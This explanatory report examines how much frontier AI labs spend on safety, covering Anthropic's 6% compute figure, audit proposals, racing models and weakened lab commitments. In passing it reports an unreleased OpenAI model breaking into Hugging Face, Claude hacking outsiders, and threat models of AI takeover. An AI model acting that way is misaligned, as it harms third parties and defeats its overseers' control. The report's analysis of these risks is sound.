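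For problems that have a good score, computing power can now replace a lot of human labour. In August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. The count of 119 safety staff there is a poor guide to how many safety experiments the company can run, but it may be a better guide to how many people are available to choose the problems and check the answers. Labs also gain an advantage over charities and universities, which have to buy their computing power and often cannot use the newest models.

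### Anthropic's figures on computing power

Anthropic devoted about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development to safety in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (17 September 2026). For the research that AI systems carried out, the share was about 12%. Safety work included alignment, interpretability and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

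Anthropic calls the figures conservative because of how it classified mixed work. Soni reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, that if a project advanced safety and capabilities equally, Anthropic counted all of its computing power as capabilities. Suppose a lab uses 100 units of research compute, with 5 going to pure safety work, 5 to work that serves both aims equally, and 90 to capabilities. Under Anthropic's rule, safety gets 5%. Splitting the mixed work evenly would raise that to 7.5%, and counting all of it as safety would raise it to 10%. Outsiders cannot tell how conservative the 6% is without knowing how much of Anthropic's research was mixed.

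Although the figure is conservative in other respects, it counts evaluations as safety work, and Anthropic needs many of them before it can release and sell a model. These evaluations are still safety work, but the company would probably do many of them even if it cared only about revenue.

A single week is also a small sample. A few big jobs use most of a lab's computing power, so a major training run that week would have lowered the safety share, and a round of tests before a release would have raised it. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly, which would be much more useful than one week's figures. The company also expects the numbers to change if the labs agree to slow down together.

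Assuming that the research total includes AI-led research, safety received a larger share of the compute in AI-led research than in research led by people. AI-led research cannot have used more than about half of the research compute, because 12% of half is already 6% of the whole. If it used a quarter, safety received about 4% of the compute in the remaining three quarters. The gap may arise because Anthropic's agents are better suited to safety projects, or because the largest training runs, which are capabilities work, count as led by people.

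Some news reports misread the figures. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote for Bloomberg that 6% to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". The percentages are actually shares of research compute, which excludes the computing power that serves customers, and they cover all safety research, not just monitoring. The source of the figures also described how Anthropic monitors its agents, which may explain the confusion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) mistakenly gives 12% as the share of research compute that AI-led research used.

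A 6% share of compute does not mean a 6% share of effort, because safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model. Some of it depends more on human expertise, a limitation that Anthropic acknowledges, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A team could spend months working out what a test for deception should measure and use almost no computing power. But Anthropic's own experiment suggests that safety researchers can now make good use of more computing power than they could a few years ago, which makes a low share harder to excuse.

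Anthropic chose to report computing power because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). An auditor can check how many hours a chip ran much more easily than how many hours an engineer spent thinking about safety.

### How much money this might be

Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale gives no figure for safety spending, but the percentages allow a rough estimate. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, for the research group Epoch AI. If 60% of that was for research, and 6% of the research compute went to safety, then:

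$10 billion × 60% × 6% = $360 million

The result is about $360 million for the quarter. It depends on several assumptions:

- The 60% is a guess, because Anthropic's published percentages do not include the split between research and customers. At 40% the result would be $240 million, and at 80% it would be $480 million.
- The week in July was typical of the whole quarter.
- All of the $10 billion paid for computing power, although You's figure also includes infrastructure.
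- An hour of computing cost the same whatever Anthropic used it for. In reality, a lab may reserve its newest and most expensive chips for large training runs.

The estimate leaves out salaries and the safeguards that check customers' requests. It could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Applying the 6% to all of Anthropic's computing power, as the Bloomberg report implied, would wrongly give $600 million.

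Money from outside the labs is easier to trace because charities and governments announce their grants. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the funder that conference papers on safety credit most often, offered about $40 million for technical safety research over five months. Britain's AI Security Institute opened a £15 million fund for alignment research in July 2025. These amounts cover different periods, so adding them up would not give a yearly total. If the estimate for Anthropic is even roughly right, its safety computing in one quarter cost several times as much as either programme.

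A charity cannot compete with an AI lab on experiments that need thousands of chips, but it can fund work that labs have reasons to avoid, such as independent evaluations, and research that needs people more than computing power.

Foundations linked to the labs could soon have far more to give than the older charities. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion in October 2025 to health and "AI resilience", without saying how it would divide the money. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions that Anthropic is contributing 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. If that means 5% of the whole company, the stock would be worth about $100 billion at the $2 trillion valuation reported before the share sale. Both commitments cover more than AI safety, and neither sum belongs in a total of safety spending until the money reaches safety projects.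 Recipients may also find it awkward to criticise the company whose shares pay for their work.

Because the totals are so uncertain, a claim that the world spends 10,000 times as much on capabilities as on safety isn't useful unless the person making it says which two sums they divided. Different choices give very different ratios. Anthropic's research compute was split 94% to other work and 6% to safety, or about 16 to 1. Anthropic's compute spending, close to $40 billion a year at the current rate, is 1,000 times Open Philanthropy's $40 million. Both calculations are correct, but the second compares all of one company's computing with a small part of everyone else's safety work.

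### A fifth, or a third

Anthropic's 6% looks low beside OpenAI's pledge of July 2023, the best-known in the field. OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over the next four years.

OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had in mid-2023, which is much less than the ongoing 20% share that many people remember. By You's estimate, OpenAI's compute spending has been growing about threefold a year. If its computing power grew at the same rate, it would be 27 times as large after three years, and a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than 1% of the total.

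OpenAI apparently did not deliver even this. In May 2024, shortly after the company closed the Superalignment team, Fortune cited unnamed people who knew the team's work and reported that it had never received anything close to 20%, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more computing power. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said publicly when he resigned that it had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI had not said how it would measure the 20% or who would check it, so outsiders had no figures to compare with the promise.

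Also in May 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than 20 other researchers asked for more in the journal Science, calling on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. In the worked example above, Anthropic's research compute costs $6 billion a quarter, so a third would be $2 billion, more than five times the estimated $360 million.

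The real gap may be smaller. Bengio and his colleagues were writing about whole budgets, including salaries, and safety's share of salaries may be higher than its share of computing power. They also included ethical use, and a company trying to reach their target could count mixed work that Anthropic assigns to capabilities. These differences probably don't account for the whole gap, but nobody can be sure without better data. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models whether a lab should take extra computing power for safety from customers or from capabilities research.

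The figure of one third is a judgement. Nobody has shown that a third would be enough to make advanced AI safe, or that a tenth would be too little. A fixed share also doesn't guarantee good projects, since a lab under pressure to reach a third could fill the quota with large, expensive experiments from which it learns little.

### Proposals for audited figures

Anthropic appears to be the only frontier lab that has published what share of its research compute goes to safety. OpenAI has started to publish useful reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, but they do not cover how the company divides its resources. OpenAI and Google DeepMind declined to give Mint their safety headcounts. Anthropic has asked other labs to publish comparable measurements, but there is no standard method, and each company would be assessing itself.

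Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that labs disclose how they use all their computing power and let an independent auditor check it. Their main aim is to make pacing possible, since a lab will be reluctant to slow down if it cannot tell whether its rivals are doing the same. The process would have four steps:

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, with details such as who started it, which chips it used and for how long.
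2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, and sorts the jobs by purpose with a mixture of AI and human judgement.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimate of the error, and descriptions of a random sample of the projects that it says are not capabilities work.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the results somewhere false statements carry a penalty. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that California law requires from large AI developers and moving later to financial disclosures or direct regulation.

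They illustrate the idea with made-up numbers for one company. When it slows down, the share of its computing power spent on capabilities falls from 66% to 20%, while the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Research that does not advance capabilities and safeguards against misuse each rise from 4% to 11%. Before the slowdown, the remaining 7% is idle. Most of the freed computing power goes to customers. But because capabilities research shrinks so much, other research rises to more than a third of all research compute, which would roughly meet the target that Bengio and his colleagues set.

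In the version of their plan on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capabilities work at 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, by about a year. They expect that a year would probably not prevent AI systems from taking over, and want governments to use that time to agree on something more durable. They also say they are not very confident in any detail of the plan.

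The share of work counted as safety depends on what counts as capabilities work. Dean and Larsen would count anything that improves capabilities, even if it also helps safety. Anthropic's less strict rule counts work as capabilities when it serves both aims equally. For example, research that stops a model from cheating on coding tasks might be mainly about safety, but it would also make the model a better programmer. Anthropic could presumably count it as safety work, while Dean and Larsen would count it as capabilities. Anthropic's 6% would probably be lower under Dean and Larsen's rule.

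In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) set out conditions for a workable definition. Limiting the activities it covers must slow AI progress even when companies relabel projects to escape the limit, and experts should be able to agree on how to apply it. The simplest definition that meets these conditions counts everything an AI company does as capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield reject it because companies could then use none of the restricted computing power for safety, and because they want the public to keep access to the models, which spreads both power and information about what AI can do.

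They settle for a more complicated definition that deliberately errs towards labelling projects as capabilities work. Mislabelling a harmless project this way would lose a little useful research, but the opposite mistake would create a loophole that lets a company use most of its computing power for capabilities work. They also think that projects using very little computing power can be ignored. Both choices make sense for a speed limit, but they work less well for measuring safety effort, because they would systematically undercount safety research and leave out projects that mostly need people.

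These audits may also be too inaccurate to measure safety work. Dean and Larsen say a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, for example by using computing power outside its own systems or misclassifying capabilities work. With extra measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing power, auditors could verify a large cut in capabilities research, but the error would be larger than the entire 4% that goes to non-capabilities research in their first example. In that case, auditors could not tell whether a lab had doubled its safety work or abandoned it.

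Outside access to the labs has so far come with conditions. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access similar to that of its own risk assessors, and has already let METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, study how much AI is speeding up its research. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where they depended on the missing material. An audit of computing power would face the same conflict, because a log detailed enough to show which projects are really about safety would also reveal to competitors what the lab is working on.

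## What economic models predict firms will leave undone, and how firms have behaved

To judge whether a lab spends too little on safety, economists compare what a safety measure is worth to the firm that pays for it with what it is worth to everyone it protects. Outsiders could not judge this from the lab's safety spending alone, even if the figure were perfectly audited.

### When a firm pays for a safety tool

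Suppose a safety tool costs $10 million and cuts the chance of a serious accident by 2 percentage points. The accident would cost society $1,000 million. The firm would bear $50 million of that in compensation, repairs and lost business, and other people would bear the rest.

Benefit to society = 0.02 × $1,000 million = $20 million

Benefit to the firm = 0.02 × $50 million = $1 million

Society would come out $10 million ahead if the firm bought the tool. But the firm would lose $9 million, so if it cares only about profit, it declines. Now suppose the tool also makes the product more attractive and brings in $12 million of extra sales, all of it profit. The firm gains $13 million and buys the tool, although the tool prevents exactly as many accidents as before. In general, the firm buys if:

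(cut in risk × firm's share of the damage) + extra profit from sales > cost

Training on human feedback became standard because it added so much to sales. A filter that stops people from getting help with nerve agents adds almost nothing to sales, and reduces them if it also blocks chemistry students. If the filter cost the firm $3 million in lost sales, the firm would have to bear $650 million of the damage, not $50 million, for the filter to break even. Firms have even less incentive to prevent accidents that several companies cause together. If five firms would split the $50 million equally, each gains only $200,000 from a tool that prevents the accident. The incentive ratings that Delaney and colleagues gave to different kinds of research follow much the same pattern.

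Sales also affect which tools firms choose when several are worth funding. Another tool might cost $10 million and bring in $12 million in sales, but cut the risk by only 0.1 percentage points. The firm would gain $12.05 million from it before costs, compared with $13 million from the original, so it has little reason to prefer the original even though that tool cuts the risk 20 times as much. If the firm expected the weaker tool to bring in $1 million more in sales, it would choose that one instead.

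In practice, nobody knows that a tool cuts the risk by 2 points, and people who run AI companies care about more than profit. The example shows what to expect from companies where those other motives are weak.

### Why racing lowers precautions

Safety work can also slow a firm down, which matters more when rivals are close behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a simple model of this problem. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

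Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, and all the teams start with the same safety level. One team considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount *ε*:

- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Beating a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*.
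- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*. It loses *ε*/*n*.

The teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, which happens at:

*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If this is 1 or more, they choose complete safety. With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and five teams choose one fifth.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

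| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the risk rises with the number of competing teams and with the enmity between them. But adding teams can lower the risk when capability matters much more than risk-taking for winning and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

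The effect of information is less intuitive. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, so a leader with a close rival takes few precautions. This complicates the case for making labs publish details of their progress. But the teams in the model cannot make agreements, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that coordination could let real teams escape the race. Labs would probably need information about one another to trust such an agreement.

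The percentages only illustrate the argument, since nobody can measure *μ* or *e* for real companies. The model also leaves out customers, courts and regulators, and in it, precautions only slow a team down. A lab would have less reason to cut safety work that also improved its product.

### When rivals can cooperate

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, treated the race between AI companies as a collective action problem, in which the companies would all be better off if they were all careful, but each expects to do better by cutting corners. They assumed that the first company to market gets at least a moderate advantage, without which companies have much less reason to race. They acknowledged that in many industries later entrants do better.

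A small game shows how their analysis works. The numbers are invented, and each is what a lab gets:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Lab is careful | 3 | 0 |
| Lab is careless | 2 | 1 |

If the lab thinks its rival will be careful with probability *q*, it expects 3*q* from being careful and 1 + *q* from being careless. Being careful is better only if *q* is above one half. Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation easier, and each corresponds to a change in the game:

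- High trust means a higher *q*.
- Shared upside means more for everyone when both are careful. Raising the 3 to 4 lowers the necessary *q* to one third.
- Low exposure means that a careful lab loses less if its rival cheats. Raising the 0 to 0.5 has the same effect.
- Low advantage means that a cheat gains less. Lowering the 2 to 1 does it too.
- Shared downside means that everyone suffers more when nobody is careful, for instance if the 1 falls to 0.5. Again *q* needs to be only one third.

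But if a lab that cheats alone gets 4 instead of 2, each lab does better by being careless whatever its rival does, and trust no longer helps. Fully automated AI research could push labs toward this situation. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, points out that a lab that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind. If a rival's AI systems could do all of its research, the same pause might put the lab several months behind.

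Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason they don't race to the bottom on safety is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make them pay for more of the harm they cause. The researchers propose that AI companies correct misconceptions about AI development, work together on shared research problems, accept more oversight, and reward those that follow safety standards.

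### Where extra safety computing should come from

A regulator could require labs to do more safety research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether labs should take the computing power for that research from serving customers or from capabilities research.

In Gan's main scenario, a lab starts with 50% of its computing power on capabilities research, 5% on safety and 45% on serving customers. Its AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top human experts in 18 months, while its total computing power doubles every six months. The danger grows as the AI improves, and safety knowledge scales down all later danger. The regulator tries to minimise the chance of a catastrophe under two limits. Customers can lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months, and no stage of AI progress can come more than a year late.

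In the model, taking computing power from customers does not delay AI development. If the lab takes it from capabilities research instead, safety researchers get more time before each new level of AI arrives, but the world is also exposed to each level's risks for longer, and customers wait longer for the finished AI. Halving the share of computing power used for capabilities research would delay the finished AI by only 4.1 months, because research speed depends on the square root of computing power and the lab keeps adding chips.

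Computing power for extra safety work can come from customers' share or from capabilities research. If customers can use more than 63.5% of all computing power once the AI is finished and the lab no longer needs capabilities research, a delay hurts them a lot, and the extra safety work should draw on their share. If they can use less than that, it should draw on capabilities research as well.

At full speed, the scenario has a 75% chance of catastrophe. Raising safety's share of computing power to 14.8% by taking it from customers lowers the chance to 58%. Doing most of the safety work early, with more than a third of computing power on safety at the start, lowers it to 51%. If the chance at full speed is 25%, the early approach lowers it to 14%.

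These figures are model outputs, not forecasts. The 75% comes from an example by the AI Futures Project. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause would cut the risk to 40%, so the large improvements partly reflect an assumption that safety research works. The main scenario also assumes that the danger ends once the AI is finished. In a variant where the danger continues, a similar rule leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe.

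The 63.5% threshold is also sensitive to how much customers value additional computing power. It falls to 43% if they value it almost as much as what they already have, and rises above 100% if its value drops off quickly. With a threshold above 100%, capabilities research should be profitable no matter how much customers can use.

In the model, capabilities research also becomes the cheaper source of compute for extra safety work when it takes more than 64% of a lab's compute spending, even if customers could use all the compute it frees. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that paying customers received at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, leaving at least 73% for everything else, and concludes that extra safety work there should come from capabilities research. But the 73% includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so the true capabilities share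 could be below 64%.

Gan's model concerns what a regulator should require, and the lab in it has no goals of its own. The accounts offer a hint about a real lab's goals. Anthropic told investors that demand for its computing power had historically exceeded supply. Gan infers that Anthropic was holding back computing power it could have sold, because it valued research more than the revenue.

### The case that the market rewards safety

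In the standard economics of product safety, a firm can have good reasons to protect its customers. Suppose customers know they would bear $600 million of the $1,000 million accident. A 2-point cut in the risk is worth $12 million to them, so they will pay up to that much more for the safer product. That is enough for the firm to buy the tool. Askell and colleagues note that if buyers and companies have perfect information and markets work well, companies should invest the right amount in safety.

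Many of the labs' customers are businesses that have security staff and could lose a lot from a faulty agent. This supports Amodei's view, reported by Semafor, that businesses want models they can easily control. Anthropic likewise wrote in its draft prospectus that "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*).

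Reputation can give a lab a reason to care about its rivals' safety. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident at any frontier lab could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation for the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Askell and colleagues describe this shared downside, and it gives labs a commercial reason to give safety methods away.

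Regulation adds to the pressure on companies. OpenAI published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code for general-purpose AI. Companies also spend heavily on safety after an embarrassment. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then added monitoring that increased its computing costs by about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

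Anthropic's "race to the top" relies on all of these pressures. The idea is that a frontier lab shows a product can succeed with a safety practice in place. Customers, employees and lawmakers then expect the same from its rivals, who adopt the practice to keep up. Safety frameworks are the best example. In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more dangerous. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Those two labs might have done this anyway, since governments were asking for such policies at the time, but the order fits Anthropic's account.

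The market argument is much stronger for reliability than for rare catastrophes. A business can see that an agent deletes files, but it cannot easily judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon. Askell and colleagues add that companies themselves may not know how dangerous their systems are. Buyers who can't check a safety claim may also reward the claim instead of the work, so a company may earn a reputation for safety by talking about it, which takes less effort than practising it. In November 2026 Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report.

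### Amodei's list and Calvin's

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, posted nine reasons to doubt that Anthropic still puts safety first. Amodei replied publicly and at length. Mowshowitz reproduced the exchange, which went roughly like this:

| Calvin's criticisms | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has its own chip team and $500 billion of computing deals. Claude leads 26% of its AI development tasks, and it spends heavily on speeding up AI research. | This is ordinary business, and it predates the call for the industry to slow down. |
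| Anthropic dropped its promise to slow or stop alone if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. It also added a weaker compliance framework with no binding rules for models used inside the company. | The company needed the flexibility. |
| Anthropic told Congress that a misconfiguration best explained incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders, and later retreated from this. It remarked that "you can't do safety from second place". It circulated a draft federal bill that would override some state safety laws. | Anthropic could have handled these better. |

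Amodei then listed things Anthropic had done for safety over the past year at a commercial cost. He said it had supported California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier labs, when regulation was politically unpopular. It had also put strict biological safeguards on its models, delayed its Mythos model, published detailed safety reports and given 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. It had clashed with the US defence department, supported export controls and refused to sell to Chinese-owned companies. He thought these actions far outweighed Calvin's list.

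A profit-maximising firm would have made some of these choices anyway. Export controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and a transparency law costs less for a company that already publishes long safety reports. The biological safeguards are better evidence that Anthropic will give up profit for safety, because they block some legitimate scientists and mostly protect people who will never pay Anthropic anything. Refusing Chinese-owned customers also gives up revenue, although the main motive may be national security. Mowshowitz accepts that the items on Amodei's list were costly, but thinks other legitimate considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases.

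Calvin's list is mostly about speed, and apart from the Mythos delay, little on Amodei's list would slow Anthropic down. Amodei sees no contradiction here, because he thinks the race to the top works far better when the company leading it is at the frontier, so Anthropic has to keep building stronger models. But supporting this argument requires evidence that rivals copy expensive practices as well as cheap ones.

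### How OpenAI and Anthropic loosened their commitments

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards its most capable models need. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

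Rodriguez sums up the clause as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well." This is broadly fair but omits the clause's conditions, which bar a lab from relaxing its rules silently or without limit. The third condition is weaker than it looks. Once a rival has released a dangerous system, one more may add only a little to the total risk, and a lab could honestly conclude that relaxing its own rules makes no meaningful difference to it. If several labs reason this way in turn, each small step can meet the condition while the total risk keeps growing. Armstrong and colleagues describe the same process, in which each team cuts its precautions slightly in response to the others.

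Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. It had pledged to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough, whatever its rivals did. Under its new policy, it would pause only if it were leading at the frontier and there were a material risk of catastrophe. The newsletter Memorandum reports that independent evaluators thought a pause would be much harder to trigger under the new policy. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that a pause by Anthropic alone would not make the world safer if less careful labs carried on.

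The race model partly supports Kaplan's reasoning. In the model, only the winner's precautions matter, so a careful team that drops out protects nobody. But his argument holds only if a pause would not influence other labs, while the race to the top depends on other labs following Anthropic's example. Both assumptions can hold if rivals copy safety measures that require little sacrifice and ignore those that would lose them the lead. In that case the race to the top will not produce pauses, which are among the most demanding measures.

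The new conditions would also work badly if every lab adopted them, because only the leading lab would ever have to stop, and only until a rival overtook it.

OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 is harder to explain with the race model. It paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned run of another kind on hold, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, strengthening its monitoring and adding safeguards earlier in development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face breach and early signs that a model called Astra might reach the framework's highest level of cyber capability. By September OpenAI had concluded that Astra had reached that level, according to its *Path to Astra*, so the old framework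 required stronger safeguards.

OpenAI stopped a large training run while its rivals continued, which a firm that cared only about winning would not have done. But it did so after its own model had attacked another company, when the risk to its reputation was unusually high. Its pauses are good evidence that incidents change behaviour, but weaker evidence that a lab would pause over a danger that had not yet damaged its reputation.

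### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic went public in November 2026. According to Wang and Soni, the company described safety work in its draft prospectus as "resource-intensive" and said the returns on its safety investments were unclear. New models drive its revenue, and it described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier.

These warnings are weaker evidence than they sound, because companies list every risk they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits. An expert on share offerings told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Uncertain returns are also compatible with the belief that the market rewards safety, since some safety work pays for itself and some does not, and the filing does not separate the two.

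A lack of cash does not limit Anthropic's safety work in the short term. In a close reading of the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026, Mowshowitz found that the company had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in mid-2026, although it had committed roughly $800 billion to future computing. He noted that Anthropic does not plan to slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate its own research. He also thought the company played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

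Shareholders have less power over Anthropic than over most companies. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance their financial interests against a mission of developing AI responsibly. Anthropic also gave its founders a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The founders can therefore accept lower profits for the sake of safety. Competition still constrains them, because a founder who believes Anthropic must lead in order to do good has the same reason to hurry as one who wants to get rich.

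### Liability and antitrust

In the opening example, the firm would buy the tool even if it brought no extra sales, provided the firm had to bear more than $500 million of the $1,000 million damage. Liability law can raise the firm's share, but it works less well for the largest accidents because a company cannot pay more than it has. Even if courts held it liable for everything, a firm worth $300 million would gain only $6 million from the tool, so it still would not buy it. Askell and colleagues add that some harms are too diffuse to attribute to one company, and that a catastrophe might leave nobody able to enforce a judgment.

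In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The case tests how far existing law reaches. If California wins a large penalty, labs will have to count more of the damage to outsiders as their own cost. The case may take years, but other labs may respond sooner to avoid being sued themselves.

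Congressman Ro Khanna called for civil liability and criminal penalties in September 2026, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Executives could face criminal penalties personally, which would partly get around the limit on what a company can pay. In a response quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company's leaked draft bill would have preserved state liability law while overriding other state rules. Mowshowitz still found the bill unacceptable because he thought the federal standard was too weak to justify replacing state law.

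Liability does little to slow the race between labs, since a lab that fears falling behind may accept more legal risk. The labs could agree to slow down together, but American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are not a sufficient defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings.

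Askell and colleagues stress that labs can cooperate on safety and still compete in research. A shared testing standard would probably be easier to defend in court than a joint limit on computing power, which directly restricts what the labs can produce. A law that imposed the same limit on every lab would avoid this legal problem, because the labs would not be agreeing to the limit among themselves.

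The US government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six AI and chip companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and to let independent auditors check their controls. Gan points out that they did not commit to how much computing power should go to safety research.

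## Which safety work experts rate as most worth funding

Funders also ask specialists how important a subject is and how much progress extra money would bring, because counts of papers, staff and dollars cannot measure either.

### What AI researchers in general want

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues. The latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, dates from December 2024 but came out in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports that 72% of respondents wanted more or much more AI safety research (*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026). That share had hardly changed from about 70% in 2023.

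AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. Removing people invited by mistake left 1,580. Researchers at frontier labs are probably underrepresented, because their employers publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts found people to invite.

The 72% is also hard to translate into funding priorities. Respondents did not have to say which kind of extra research they wanted or what they would give up to pay for it. According to Portfolio, 83% thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Someone who wants better deepfake detection and someone who wants to contain scheming AI agents would both count towards the 72%.

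Wanting more safety research also doesn't mean wanting slower AI progress. Asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% of respondents chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. A poll by the outlet Cybernews in October 2026 found that nearly four in ten researchers favoured slowing the most advanced systems (Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*), but it had only 103 respondents.

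General AI researchers may also know little about the options. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, and 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many of the experts did not know specific AI safety concepts, and the least concerned knew the fewest. Learning about the field may make people worry, or people who aren't worried may not read about it. Either way, a funder choosing between safety subjects needs advice from people who work on them.

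### How 53 specialists scored the field

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked such people to compare research areas directly. They divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas, grouped in 20 categories. Each respondent picked the categories that matched their expertise and marked how far they agreed with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

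- Importance: solving the area's core problems and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- Tractability: about $10 million of extra targeted funding over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

They then multiplied the two averages:

promise = average importance × average tractability

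The maximum is 25. These areas came top, with the number of ratings in brackets:

| Rank | Research area | Promise | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
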